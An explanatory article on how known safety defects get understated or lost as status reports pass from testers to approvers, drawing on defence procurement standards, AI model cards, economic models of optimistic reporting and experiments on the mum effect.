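# How Status Reports on Unfixed Safety Defects Shape Sign-Offs and Documentation

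## How a known defect reaches the person who signs

A status report is a periodic account of a project's progress and problems. The people who build a system write it for the people who decide whether anyone may use, buy or release that system. In a large project, the decision-makers may see little else. This arrangement is common to weapons, public software and AI models because senior officials cannot review every defect themselves. Someone who approves a fighter aircraft, for example, does not have the weeks this would take and usually lacks the training.

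Most complex systems enter service with defects that their builders know about. Safety depends a good deal on whether the approver, the person or board whose signature lets the system go ahead, also knows about them in enough detail to judge them. The developer, the company or team that builds the system and reports on its condition, has that detail. Its account passes through several people before reaching the approver, and each of them shortens it. The easiest way to see where detail is lost is to follow one invented defect from its discovery to the user's manual.

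### The tester's record

Suppose an army is buying a supply truck with an electronic parking brake. During a winter trial, a tester parks the truck on a slope and restarts the engine. The brake releases for about two seconds before it grips again, and the truck rolls half a metre. The brake releases on 3 of her 40 restarts during the trial, all among the 12 she makes below freezing.

She files a deficiency, which is a recorded defect or shortfall. It stays open until somebody fixes it or formally closes it. A team may close a deficiency because a repair passed a retest, because the entry duplicates another, because nobody could reproduce the fault, or because managers decided to accept the defect. Someone who later sees only the word "closed" cannot tell why it was closed.

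Information can go missing even here. If the form has a box for the failure rate but none for the temperature, the record shows 3 in 40, or 7.5 percent, when the rate in the cold was 3 in 12, or 25 percent. Both samples are small, and another week of testing could change either rate. Still, the second rate is the one that matters to a driver on a mountain road in January, and only the tester, or someone who goes back to her notes, can supply it. She is probably working on something else by the time the truck comes up for approval.

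### The severity category

Next, a small board of engineers from the developer and the customer ranks the deficiency by how bad its consequences could be. That rank is its severity category. US military programmes use two, and the F-35 fighter programme's wording is public: Defense News' *FAQ your guide to understanding how the military rates F-35 technical shortfalls* (2019) draws on programme documents that the outlet had obtained. A Category 1 deficiency meets at least one of these conditions:

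- it could kill, severely injure or sicken someone;
- it could destroy or damage the aircraft or its equipment;
- it critically restricts the operator's readiness for combat;
- it keeps the jet from performing well enough for its primary or secondary missions;
- it stops work on the production line;
- it blocks test points that are critical to the mission.

Category 2 is for lesser concerns, which Defense News described in a later article as needing monitoring but unlikely to affect operations. Dan Grazier, who followed military programmes for the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, thought this description understated the problems. He told the outlet that they still affect how the aircraft performs.

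A deficiency that stops an assembly line gets the same Category 1 rank as one that could kill someone, so a count of Category 1 deficiencies doesn't show how many are safety hazards. The safety conditions use the word "could" and set no minimum probability. This wording looks strict, but in practice it leads people to argue about what counts as possible.

In the truck example, a brake that lets go on a slope could kill somebody standing behind the truck, which makes the deficiency Category 1 by the F-35 wording. Then an engineer on the board points out that the driver's manual already requires wheel chocks on any slope, and that a chocked truck cannot roll. The board settles on Category 2. That may be right, but the rank now depends on drivers using the chocks even when they are tired at night. The register, the project's running list of deficiencies, records the rank but not this assumption.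 Any member of the board could fix this by adding "provided that drivers use chocks" to the entry.

A board may also reclassify a deficiency, moving it to a less serious category long after the original rating. It can do this after a full repair, a partial one or none at all. The F-35 programme office downgraded five Category 1 deficiencies even though, Defense News reported, its fixes had not completely eliminated the problems.

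### The team's summary and the manager's

The truck's project team issues a status report once a month, and this interval, called the reporting period, can keep a defect's early rating from the approver. Suppose the team stops collecting data on the 25th and the tester files her brake deficiency on the 27th. The defect then doesn't appear in a report for another month, and during that month the board ranks it Category 2. The approver never sees a report with an open Category 1 brake defect, even if the tester's provisional rating was Category 1 for two weeks and nobody hid anything. A standing rule that possible Category 1 findings go to the approver at once would have avoided the gap.

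When the team does report, it writes a line such as "48 open deficiencies, down from 55; none in Category 1". The brake is one of the 48. The drop of 7 may be progress, but the count would also fall by 7 if the team closed 17 old entries for administrative reasons while testers found 10 new faults. The team could give the reason for each closure. If it doesn't, anyone with access to the register can check.

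A manager now reduces the team's four pages to one row in a table for the programme board, next to rows for the engine, the electronics, training and spare parts. Often the row is just a colour, with green for on course, amber for trouble the team expects to handle, and red for trouble that needs help from above. Organisations draw these lines differently, which is also a problem. The manager rates the braking system green. If her rule is that the worst open item sets the colour, a dangerous brake would rule out green, but if the colour is her overall impression, nine healthy components can outweigh the faulty one. The board cannot tell from the colour which rule she followed. If she had chosen amber, it could not tell whether the trouble was a rolling truck or a late supplier. The people who wrote the four pages are best placed to object, provided that somebody shows them the row before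 it goes to the board.

So far everyone has behaved honestly, and the approver still knows almost nothing about the brake. Any summary loses some information this way, and that loss is a baseline for judging claims that somebody misled an approver.

### The signature

Sign-off is the formal approval that a system is safe or ready enough for its next stage. That stage might be a trial, a delivery or initial operating capability (IOC), the declared point at which a first military unit can use new equipment on operations. The approver may be a general, a company executive, a board or, in a British government programme, the senior responsible owner, the official personally accountable for the programme.

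In some industries the approver also receives a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the truck, the case might argue in part that a parked truck does not roll away because the brake holds and drivers chock the wheels. The case should state the assumption about chocks, since the argument fails without it, but an approver who reads only the conclusion will miss it.

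If the brake remains unrepaired, someone has to decide whether to go ahead anyway. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named authority to proceed although a known risk remains. The US military has a graded system for this. Its basis is MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard that the Department of Defense (2012) issued for hardware and software alike. Engineers working to the standard eliminate hazards where they can and minimise the risk where they cannot. They grade each risk by the severity of the possible accident and by its probability:

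| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Higher risks must be accepted by more senior officials. The standard refers to a separate rule, DoD Instruction 5000.02, for the list of who may sign. Under the interim version of November 2013, high risks were accepted by a component acquisition executive, who heads procurement for a military service, serious risks by an official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and medium and low risks by the program manager. The most senior of these officials can be far removed from testing. Under the U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 5100.24B* (2007),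 an assistant secretary of the Navy accepted high risks. In 2020 the Department of Defense moved the systems engineering part of Instruction 5000.02, which had contained the 2013 list, into a new rule, *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering of Defense Systems*.

The great merit of a graded signature is that it sends grave risks up past managers who might prefer to keep them, but the people below do the grading. A death counts as catastrophic, so the truck's brake belongs in the left-hand column of the matrix. If the engineers judge a fatal roll "occasional", the risk is high and the acquisition executive must sign. If they judge it "remote", the risk is serious and goes to the program executive officer. If they judge it "improbable", the risk is medium and goes to the program manager, who also answers for the truck's schedule. The engineers' choice of word for the same brake depends on whether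 they start from 25 percent or 7.5 percent and on how far they trust drivers to use chocks, so details dropped in the first weeks can decide who signs a year later.

The previous edition of the standard used "residual" risk to mean the risk left once engineers had carried out or exhausted every mitigation, so the person signing could wait for as long as work continued. In March 2007 the department changed its policy to require acceptance before any exposure of people, equipment or the environment, and the 2012 edition dropped the term. Under that policy, somebody must accept the brake's risk before the next test crew restarts the truck on a slope.

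Air Force guidance from 2015 pairs the person accepting the risk with a user representative of equal rank, so if a general accepts the risk, the representative is also a general. For a trial, the representative comes from the command or agency responsible for the people who will face the risk. The representative could help recover lost information, because an officer from a transport unit, for example, is likely to know whether drivers actually chock their wheels.

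### What the users learn

The last document in the chain is the manual for the people who will use the truck. It might include a warning that the parking brake can release briefly on restart below freezing, and an instruction to chock the wheels. A vaguer note that brake performance varies with temperature would also be true, but drivers couldn't act on it. If the approver accepted the risk on condition that drivers use chocks, the vaguer wording removes the basis for that acceptance, because it gives drivers no particular reason to use them. The developer or the approver can correct the manual before delivery. After that, the correction has to come from users who report incidents.

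AI developers publish their own versions of such documents. They tend to use the term "failure modes", meaning particular ways a system goes wrong, more than "deficiencies". Researchers first proposed model cards in 2018. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox et al., 2025) describes them as short, readable documents that accompany a machine learning model and explain what it is for and how to use it responsibly. A system card also covers the data, interfaces and safeguards around the model, on the reasoning that risk arises in the whole product and not in the model alone. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their leading models, Google mostly publishes model cards, and Microsoft publishes "transparency notes" that serve much the same purpose.

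A known, unfixed failure would normally appear in a card's limitations section. But Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that developers follow no common structure, which makes their products hard to compare. A customer who finds no mention of a failure cannot easily tell whether the developer looked for it and found nothing, or never looked. The same authors had earlier proposed adding a "scope" field to model cards to exclude known issues that the producer cannot or does not intend to resolve. Whether such a field would help customers depends on how developers fill it in, since a list of the excluded issues would be much more useful than a general disclaimer.

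### Error, optimism, silence and acceptance

Suppose the truck goes into service and rolls into a soldier on a frozen hillside. The injury could have come about in any of four ways, which people easily confuse.

The error may have been honest. The engineers wrongly believed that drivers always chock their wheels, and they rated the brake accordingly. Better testing might have corrected them, but more candour would not have, because they had already reported what they believed.

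A status report that understates a defect may result from optimistic bias, which here means reporting a condition as better than the reporter believes it to be. For example, a manager thinks the braking system is amber but writes green, perhaps because she expects a repair by next month. In everyday speech, "optimism" also covers sincere overconfidence, but here a manager who writes green because she believes the brake is fine has made an honest error, not shown optimistic bias.

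Silence is harder to identify because every summary omits something, so an omission alone proves little. An omission counts as silence here when the writer knows of the problem, has good reason to think the approver would want to hear of it, and still leaves it out. The team leader knows that every release happened in the cold and doesn't mention it, though every sentence he writes is accurate. Psychologists call people's reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect.

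The official may instead have accepted the risk openly. In this case, the team reported 3 releases in 12 cold restarts, explained the assumption about chocks, and described what a rolling truck could do. The official, who had the right authority, read this, judged that the army needed the trucks that winter, and signed on condition that the manual carry a clear warning. The soldier was still hurt. Some may think the decision was bad, and the official should have to defend it, but nobody misreported anything. Signing with a known defect can be entirely proper if the approver fully understands the defect.

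Only optimistic bias and silence are misreporting, and outsiders have difficulty telling them from error. A green status rating looks the same whether or not the manager believed it. To distinguish the cases, an investigator needs evidence of what the reporter thought at the time, such as an email, testimony, or a private rating to compare with the public one. Official inquiries, such as those into the British Army's Ajax armoured vehicle, can seek such evidence. A defect register provides much less of it, and may show that a deficiency changed category without a repair but not the motive for the change.

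These histories can also combine. If the team leader kept quiet about the cold, the right official may still have signed the right form, giving the army a risk acceptance that is valid on paper. But the official accepted a 7.5 percent release rate, and drivers in winter face a rate nearer 25 percent. Approvers can protect themselves a little by asking for the register entry as well as the summary, and for the name of the tester who wrote the entry.

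## Models of why reports lean optimistic

Researchers have built formal models of several reasons a manager might report a system as green while believing it is amber. Each model describes a simplified situation with fixed rules, from which one can calculate what a self-interested manager would do. The calculations can show how much damage modest misreporting does and what evidence would rule out an explanation, but they cannot prove that real managers behave this way.

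### Misjudging the project, then shading the report

Snow and Keil (2002), in *The challenge of accurate software project status reporting*, modelled status reporting in two stages. The project manager first judges the state of the project, perhaps wrongly, and then decides what to write, which may make the project look better than she thinks it is. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) uses the same split, calling the mistaken judgement "error", the slant "bias" and the two combined "distortion". In that analysis, distortion can make the reported status differ very widely from the true status, and the size of the difference depends heavily on the bias.

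An approver can miss most red projects even if everyone in the reporting chain is right or candid four times out of five. Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 projects are truly red and their managers recognise each one with probability 0.8, so they see 240 as red. Each red rating then goes through three layers of management, and each layer passes it on with probability 0.8 or otherwise changes it to green. About 192 red ratings survive the first layer, 154 the second and 123 the third, so the approver sees red for only 41 percent (0.8⁴) of the truly red projects.

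Suppose also that 95 percent of the 700 sound projects, or 665, reach the approver as green. The 177 red projects whose ratings somebody misjudged or changed also reach him as green, so 21 percent of his 842 green reports belong to red projects. Before reading a report, he would have put the chance of red at 30 percent, so a green report lowers his estimate by only nine points. He learns far more from a red report, because 78 percent of his red reports are true.

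If the three layers had passed on every rating unchanged, 8 percent of green reports would have belonged to red projects. If the managers had judged perfectly but the layers had shaded the ratings as before, the figure would have been 17 percent. Shading therefore contributes more to the error than misjudgement in this example, partly because it can occur three times and misjudgement only once.

The 41 percent figure also assumes that each layer decides independently. If instead a fifth of the recognised red projects are in divisions where the first layer changes every red to green, and managers elsewhere pass every red on, the approver sees red for 64 percent of the red projects. Anyone who multiplies probabilities down a reporting chain therefore needs to know whether managers at every level shade reports on the same projects.

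Managers can also shade their reports toward pessimism. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, pessimists give the most accurate reports because their pessimism tends to offset their errors. This should hold where errors mostly make the project look better than it is and the pessimist shades only a little. It does not hold in the example above, where a manager who turned a quarter of her green judgements into red would correctly flag 15 more of the 1,000 projects and wrongly flag about 166. She would do less harm if she could use an amber category between green and red.

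Testing the two-stage model requires three ratings of the same project: the one in the report, the manager's private one, and an outside assessor's. If the private ratings matched the reports and both differed from the assessor's, error alone would explain the gap, and the second stage, shading, would be unnecessary. Surveys of project managers have measured how often they shade their reports, but the model assumes that they do so without explaining why. An explanation has to consider what managers gain by shading.

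### What a warning costs

Economists study such gains with a "principal", who pays for work, and an "agent", who does it and knows more about it. Here the principal is the approver and the agent is the manager. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) models a manager who first chooses whether to work hard, which the approver cannot see. She then learns privately how likely the project is to succeed and reports a figure, which may be false. The approver decides what to do, both see whether the project succeeds, and he pays her under a contract they signed at the start. Each cares only about their own average gain, and her pay cannot fall below a fixed minimum.

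If the approver has no power to cancel the project, he doesn't have to pay extra for honest warnings. The best contract then pays the person reporting a bonus for success and the minimum for failure, whatever she reported, so she gains nothing by lying. He can also act on the warning, as long as his action doesn't obscure how the project would have turned out. Levitt and Snyder's example is an investment in an alternative technology that pays off only if the in-house project fails. In the case of the army truck, the approver could order a second brake from another supplier while trials of the first continue.

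This changes if the approver can cancel the project. Suppose a cancelled project earns the manager only her minimum pay. Even if she privately thinks the project has only a 10 percent chance of success, she prefers that chance of a bonus to none, so she reports that all is well. The approver's threat to cancel, which was meant to avoid waste, leads her to hide her doubts.

An employer can encourage a project manager to report bad news by paying her something when her warning leads to cancellation. In the best contract, this payment is less than the reward for success but more than the pay for a failure she did not warn about. The payment also weakens her incentive to work hard, because slacking makes bad prospects more likely and she can now be paid for reporting them. Cancelling also means the employer never sees the project's outcome, his only evidence of how hard she worked. To keep her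 working hard, he must therefore raise the bonus for success as well.

Invented numbers, put through Levitt and Snyder's formulas, illustrate the size of the effect. If the manager coasts, her project's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from zero to one. If she works hard, she gets the better of two such draws, which raises the average chance of success from one half to two thirds. She would need £10,000 to make up for the extra effort. Without cancellation, a success bonus of £60,000 is just enough, since a sixth of £60,000 is £10,000. If the approver cancels every project whose chance is below one half, the success bonus has to double to £120,000. The payment for a warning has to be £60,000, because a manager whose project has exactly a one-half chance could stay silent and have an even chance of £120,000. Her expected bonus, including any payment for a warning, rises from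 £40,000 to £85,000.

The approver can reduce what he must pay the manager by promising not to cancel some projects that he expects to lose a little money. Cancelling a project near the break-even point saves him almost nothing but still weakens her reason to work. The promise is hard to keep, because once he has heard the warning he would rather cancel. Levitt and Snyder show that if he cannot bind himself to it, he may do best to give up on warnings altogether. He can avoid this problem by letting the manager decide whether to cancel, at the same rates of pay. It can also be avoided if he is too busy to interfere.

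Neither approach suits a safety decision very well. An approver can promise to tolerate a slightly unprofitable project but can hardly promise to let a truck with a dangerous brake go ahead, and few people would want the truck's project manager to make the final decision. Safety approvers are therefore close to the case in which honesty costs the most. The model also assumes that failure happens while it can still affect the manager's pay. If the brake injures somebody six years later, the manager has probably moved to another job, so she avoids the low pay for a failure she didn't warn about.

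Levitt and Snyder mention two kinds of people who need little incentive to be candid. An airline need not worry about a pilot's willingness to report a fault, because the pilot flies in the same aircraft. Independent auditors did not do the work, so they have no reason to hide its faults. However, research on state government managers who reported to an oversight board for computer projects found that in several cases the arrival of auditors made matters worse, according to a summary in Carrier Management (2014), a trade outlet. Project staff tried to thwart the auditors' questions, the auditors concluded that the staff were incompetent or deceptive and looked harder, and the staff misreported more. The auditors may have been candid, but they still depended on what the staff told them.

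Levitt and Snyder wrote that they could not test the model directly because it was stylised and systematic data were lacking, and they offered anecdotes instead. Researchers could conceivably test it by comparing units where a warning usually leads to cancellation with similar units where it usually leads to a backup plan. If warnings were equally common in both, the central mechanism would be wrong, or too weak to matter.

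### Deadlines and claims of progress

A manager can also mislead an approver by falsely reporting progress, such as a finished repair. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, studied how deadlines encourage this. In their model, a project needs two breakthroughs in sequence. Each arrives at random, but only while the manager is working and not diverting the budget to her own purposes. Only she sees the first breakthrough, while the second is visible to everyone because it completes the project.

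When a project needs two breakthroughs and has only a final deadline, a manager who still lacks the first near the end has too little time left for both, so she stops trying and diverts the rest of the budget. An interim deadline, after which the approver ends any project that hasn't passed the first stage, would work well if he could verify progress. Because he can't, a manager without a breakthrough falsely claims one just before the interim deadline and diverts the money until the final deadline.

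Green and Taylor's solution is a soft deadline. Until that date, the approver guarantees funding and needs no reports. On that date, he asks the manager whether the first breakthrough has happened. If she says yes, she gets a fairly short, final deadline for the second. If she says no, a probation begins in which the approver ends the project at random, with a constant probability per unit of time. If she reports a breakthrough during probation, she gets the same final deadline as if she had said yes at the soft deadline.

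Suppose that each stage takes six months of honest work on average and costs £1 million per six months, that the manager could divert all of this money for herself, and that the finished project is worth £10 million. Under Green and Taylor's equations, the soft deadline then falls at about a year, and a manager who reports progress gets about eight more months to finish. For a manager who makes no progress and reports none, the probation also lasts eight months on average. She has nothing to gain by lying, because a false report would get her eight months of diverted money for certain and she can expect just as much from telling the truth. A manager who really has made the breakthrough prefers a certain eight months to a probation of uncertain length, so she reports it.

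The approver also does better if the manager must spend a little time and effort on a form to claim progress. A manager without progress would have to fill in the form for any false claim, while one with real progress may finish before the soft deadline and never file it. The benefit disappears if the form is too burdensome. It also depends on requiring the form for good news, because requiring one to report a defect gives people a reason to keep quiet.

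The scheme is demanding because the approver must commit to a lottery and then carry out the result, even against a manager who seems close to finishing. Green and Taylor know of no funding body that explicitly sets random deadlines, but they see a resemblance in research funders' vague penalties for late progress reports. In a related model by Feng, Westerfield and colleagues, projects can suffer setbacks, and a late setback leads to a random choice between cancellation and an extension. A project may run far past its schedule and still be cancelled. A sponsor who cannot commit to the random choice grants more time, a pattern familiar from large procurements.

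In both models the approver designs the reporting. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) instead lets an agent design it, one who faces a fixed deadline and wants the funding to last. If the project looks promising enough at the start, the agent commits to announcing only its completion. Otherwise the agent also promises to disclose a missed interim milestone, because nobody would fund the project without that promise. A developer who chooses its own reporting rules may therefore promise to report bad news only when it can't get funding otherwise.

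Green and Taylor's result assumes that everyone can tell when the project is complete, which limits how well it applies to safety. A truck with a brake that slips in the cold can look complete to everyone except its testers. The argument applies better to smaller claims inside a project, such as "the brake repair has passed its retest". It implies that unfounded claims of this kind bunch just before firm milestones, which an auditor could check. If they were spread evenly over the calendar, or just as common under flexible deadlines, that would count against the model.

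### The liars' club

The models so far have one manager reporting to one approver, but large projects have many teams, and each team's best report depends on what the others admit. *The Liar's Club* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) takes its title from the name that people at a major defence contractor gave to the weekly meetings of project team leaders. Each leader concealed that their own subsystem was late and hoped that someone else would have to admit a delay first. That admission would push back everyone's schedule, giving the other teams time to catch up without taking any blame.

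Ford and Sterman compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. For the team leaders, cooperating means keeping quiet about problems. If everyone does so, the schedule stands and nobody is blamed, so they all gain a little. A leader who exposes only the other teams' problems gains more, because the schedule slips and the others take the blame. If all the teams expose one another, they all face management's anger. If the leaders met only once, each would be tempted to expose the others. But they meet every week and expect to work together on the next project, so they keep quiet for fear of retaliation.

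They also found simpler motives in their interviews and fieldwork. Engineers at one electronics company put off revealing problems because each one meant time-consuming work under the company's change notice process. A manager at a car maker said a basic rule of engineering culture was "don't tell someone you have a problem unless you have the solution". Teams that hide rework (work they know they must redo) also appear to be on time, attract less attention from management and can spread their repairs over a longer period.

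Ford and Sterman then simulated how this concealment affects a project, using a computer model of chip development at a semiconductor company. They fitted the model to a real project that they called Python. Its managers planned for 39 weeks, but it took 69. The project was 73 percent complete at the original deadline, after which weekly progress fell by half. In the simulation, a team that conceals a flaw approves the faulty work and passes it on, and other teams build on it until testers find the flaw. Concealment delays the start of the correction but doesn't lower the quality of the original work.

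| Simulated result | No rework concealed | All rework concealed |
|---|---|---|
| Time to completion | 62 weeks | 77 weeks |
| Total work done, as a share of project scope | 134% | 200% |
| Errors left in the released product, as a share of scope | under 1% | 6.8% |
| Time saved by overlapping the stages 50% more | almost 30 weeks | 11 weeks |

For most of the original 39 weeks, the dishonest project appears to be ahead of the honest one, so an approver who compared them halfway through would probably have praised the dishonest one. Later, the dishonest project's reported completion falls for about ten weeks as testers discover what the other teams had hidden.

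Even with full honesty, the simulated project is 23 weeks late. Concealment adds another 15 weeks, about two fifths of the total delay, and the rest comes from ordinary mistakes and overlapping work. Concealment has a proportionally much larger effect on quality, and this result matters most for safety because approvers cannot accept a risk they haven't been told about. The remaining errors are mostly flaws in the original definition of the product, and testers who check a product against its specification can't find a flaw in the specification itself. If the army asked for a brake that holds on a slope but didn't mention frost, a brake that slips in frost could pass every test.

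The table compares extremes, but for the real Python project, Ford and Sterman estimated that teams in the early phases had concealed half of the rework they discovered. They wrote that their fieldwork suggested many projects exceed this. But they chose the figure to make the model fit Python's history, so the good fit is weak evidence that concealment happened. A model with slower testing or more initial errors might fit as well. They also assumed that the final testers find and report every error they can. In a real project, testers miss some errors and may hide others under deadline pressure, so the model probably understates the damage.

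Engineers' own notes would be better evidence. If the notes showed that teams had reported flaws within days of finding them, and the project had still stalled near the end, concealment could not have been the cause. If they showed that teams had waited weeks to report flaws, mostly before deadlines, the liars' club explanation would look much more plausible.

### How long until the next report

Both the car maker's rule and the club reward people for waiting, so the time until the next report ought to matter. In a small invented model, a manager learns of a defect just before her monthly report. Let p be the chance that her team fixes it before the next report, c the penalty for admitting it now, and d the extra penalty for admitting it late. If she hides it, with probability p she never has to mention it. Otherwise she incurs both c and d a month later. Her expected penalty from hiding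 is (1 − p)(c + d), and she does better by hiding the defect whenever this is less than c.

Suppose a team has a 30 percent chance of fixing a defect within the month, and its manager loses 10 by admitting the defect now, or that 10 plus a penalty of 3 by admitting it late. The expected loss from hiding it is then 0.7 × 13, or 9.1, so the manager does better to hide it. If reports come every two weeks instead, the chance of a fix in time drops to about 16 percent and the expected loss from hiding rises to 10.9, so the manager does better to admit the defect. But if the penalty also halves, on the reasoning that two weeks late is only half as bad as a month late, the expected loss is 9.6 and hiding is again the better choice for the manager.

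| Reporting period | Chance of a fix in time | Penalty for lateness | Cost of hiding | Cost of admitting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.30 | 3 | 9.1 | 10 |
| Two weeks | 0.16 | 3 | 10.9 | 10 |
| Two weeks | 0.16 | 1.5 | 9.6 | 10 |

In the last case, hiding remains the better choice even with still shorter reporting periods. With four reports a month and a quarter of the penalty, the expected loss from hiding is 9.8, compared with 10 from admitting. More frequent reports bring the loss from hiding closer to 10 but never to 10, because shorter periods reduce both the team's chance of a timely fix and the penalty. With these numbers, the penalty has to grow by more than about 3.6 for each month of delay before frequent reporting can make admitting the better choice. If the penalty grows by 4 a month, the loss from hiding is 9.8 under monthly reports, so hiding is still better, but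 10.04 under fortnightly ones, so admitting is slightly better. An organisation that wants early admissions should therefore set the penalty for lateness before it asks for more reports.

The model also assumes that the manager must admit the defect in the next report if it is still open. In practice she might hide it again. If she hides it for both fortnights and then receives a single penalty of 3, her expected cost is 9.1, the same as under monthly reporting. If she receives a penalty of 3 for each report that omitted the defect, her expected cost rises to 11.2 and she is better off admitting the defect at once. Penalising each report requires a record of when she first knew, which is a good reason to put discovery dates in a defect register.

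Overconfidence also makes hiding a defect more attractive. A manager who mistakenly believes the chance of a fix is one half would expect to lose only 6.5 by hiding the defect. The penalty would have to exceed 10, more than three times its level in the example, for her to prefer speaking up. An honest error about the repair can therefore lead to a dishonest report about the defect, so an investigator who finds one shouldn't rule out the other.

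Companies with shareholders face something close to the penalty d, because shareholders can sue if managers fail to disclose bad news. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models such a company over time. In the model, the risk of litigation crowds out voluntary disclosure of good news, and a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get information to investors. Similarly, an approver can take some comfort from a report that mentions no defects if managers face a real penalty for hiding them, but can infer very little from it if they don't.

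Ford and Sterman's argument is a reason to doubt that frequent reports help, because more meetings among the same team leaders give them more chances to reward silence and punish a colleague who breaks it. Shorter reporting periods should therefore work best where each team reports separately to someone outside the group, and may work badly where all the leaders report to one another. Neither Ford and Sterman's simulation nor the invented model can show how strong this effect is.

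Experiments on time pressure can test whether people hold back bad news as a deadline approaches, but the invented model also predicts that managers will hide defects they expect to fix soon and report those that will take longer. An investigator could check this by comparing the discovery dates in a defect register with the status reports that followed. If the reports omitted quick and slow repairs equally often, the chance of a fix would not explain the omissions. The inequality also includes only the consequences for the manager. It leaves out the risk to test crews, who keep restarting the truck on slopes during the month she hides the brake defect.

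## Experiments on reporting bad news

The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the mum effect in 1970, after people's habit of keeping "mum about unpleasant messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, earlier research had supported the effect only indirectly because its participants were also trying to make a good impression. Rosen and Tesser designed an experiment without the usual reasons for silence, such as something the recipient had done to the messenger or an obvious punishment for delivering the message. Their participants were still more reluctant to pass on bad news than good news.

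Park's doctoral dissertation, *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (2007), cites three explanations from a review by Tesser and Rosen. People may keep quiet to protect themselves, to spare the recipient, or because they think silence is expected. Incentive theory explains only the first motive. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 participants, supports the second. Participants were most reluctant to share bad news, whether the recipient contacted them in person, by text message or by email. Their reluctance was more consistent with a private fear of causing distress than with a concern for appearances. If so, some reluctance would remain even in a company that never punished anyone for giving a warning.

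O'Neal, Levine and Frank (1979), in *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt and counted how many the finders returned. When the message was important, finders returned more cards with good news for the recipient than with bad news. When it was unimportant, there was no such difference. This pattern held in every city but Madrid. The finders didn't know the recipient and had no job at risk, so the experiment isolates people's reluctance to pass on bad news well but leaves out most of what a project manager worries about.

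### The whistle-blowing model

Experiments on software projects study how people report bad news at work. Most test a model that the whistle-blowing researchers Dozier and Miceli published in 1985, based on earlier work about why bystanders do or don't help in an emergency. In their model, a person notices a problem, judges whether somebody ought to report it, decides whether that responsibility is hers, and then becomes willing or unwilling to act.

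The army truck's brake slip could go unreported at any of these steps. A mechanic might not notice it, or might think it too small to mention. He might think it serious but assume the tester has already reported it. Or he might accept that reporting it is his job but keep quiet because he is afraid of his boss. Training could help him notice the slip, and a rule naming who must report could keep him from assuming the tester had done it, but neither would do much to reduce his fear.

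In a typical experiment, students read a page about a software project and imagine that they work on it. The page describes a serious problem they have just found, so the researchers test only the three steps other than noticing. In Park's experiments, the students then rated how willing they were to tell the boss immediately, how likely they were to go to the boss in person, and how likely they were to avoid doing so. The researchers reversed the scale for the last answer, so that 7 always meant most willing and 1 least.

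Park fitted the model to two such experiments and reported the links between steps as standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.5 means that a person one standard deviation higher on the earlier step tends to be half a standard deviation higher on the later one, with the other measured influences held constant. The coefficients were 0.58 and 0.61 for the link from "somebody ought to report this" to "it is my responsibility", and 0.57 and 0.49 for the link from responsibility to willingness to report.

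These links are fairly strong, but they don't establish the order of the steps. The researchers randomly assigned the scenarios, not the feelings of responsibility, and they measured all three steps in one questionnaire. A student who had already decided to tell the boss might well have said afterwards that she felt responsible.

### How bad the failure would be

In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) used a scenario in which they varied how much harm the project's failure would do if nobody spoke up and how serious the wrongdoing observed by the participant was. Greater perceived impact and worse wrongdoing both strengthened the judgement that somebody should report the project's status. According to Park, their model explained 24 percent of the variation in willingness to report. When asked separately about reporting inside and outside the organisation,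 participants who thought the news should come out felt more responsible for telling somebody inside, but not for telling an outsider.

Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, repeated this experiment almost exactly. They again found the link from judgement to responsibility only for reporting inside the organisation. But a higher perceived risk no longer reliably made participants more likely to think that somebody should report, and wrongdoing had no significant effect on their sense of responsibility. In the last step, participants who felt more responsible were less reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command in the original experiment, but more reluctant in the replication.

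Petter and colleagues suggested that company scandals, and the laws that followed, may have changed how people respond to such scenarios. The different result could also be due to chance. Park's two experiments agree with the original study about the last step, so the evidence still leans toward the original finding, but they used students from a single region, and Park's supervisor had co-written the original study. The replication is a good reason not to treat the model as settled, especially since the disputed step is the one closest to action.

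Impact did make a large difference in one of Park's experiments, which was also unusual because some of its scenarios put lives at stake. The experiment had usable data from 155 undergraduates. Half of the scenarios concerned software for a cancer radiation machine, which thousands of hospitals would install the following week. The participant had found a bug that could give patients a lethal dose. In the other half, the software managed investments and the bug could bankrupt clients. Within each half, the bug would affect either 99 percent of the people using the system or one in a billion.

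The participants read that they hadn't caused the bug, would face no personal liability and could keep it secret for ever. They also read that their boss disliked such news and that the company had fired people for reporting it. Their average willingness to report, on the seven-point scale, was as follows:

| People affected by the bug | Lethal radiation | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 6.26 | 5.89 |
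| One in a billion | 5.14 | 4.71 |

Raising the share of people affected raised willingness by about 1.1 points, or 0.8 of a standard deviation. This is a big effect by the standards of psychology, but it came from comparing two very different shares. Most real arguments about a defect concern values in between, such as whether a brake slips in 7.5 or 25 percent of restarts, and the experiment can't show whether a difference of that size would change anyone's mind.

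Danger to life made much less difference. Participants rated the public impact of lethal radiation and of bankruptcy almost equally. They were about 0.4 points more willing to report the radiation bug, but a rough calculation from Park's group averages and spreads suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twelve. With only 155 participants, the study can't rule out a modest difference between how people treat lethal and costly defects. Still, the result gives little support to the assumption that safety warnings will get through where financial warnings don't.

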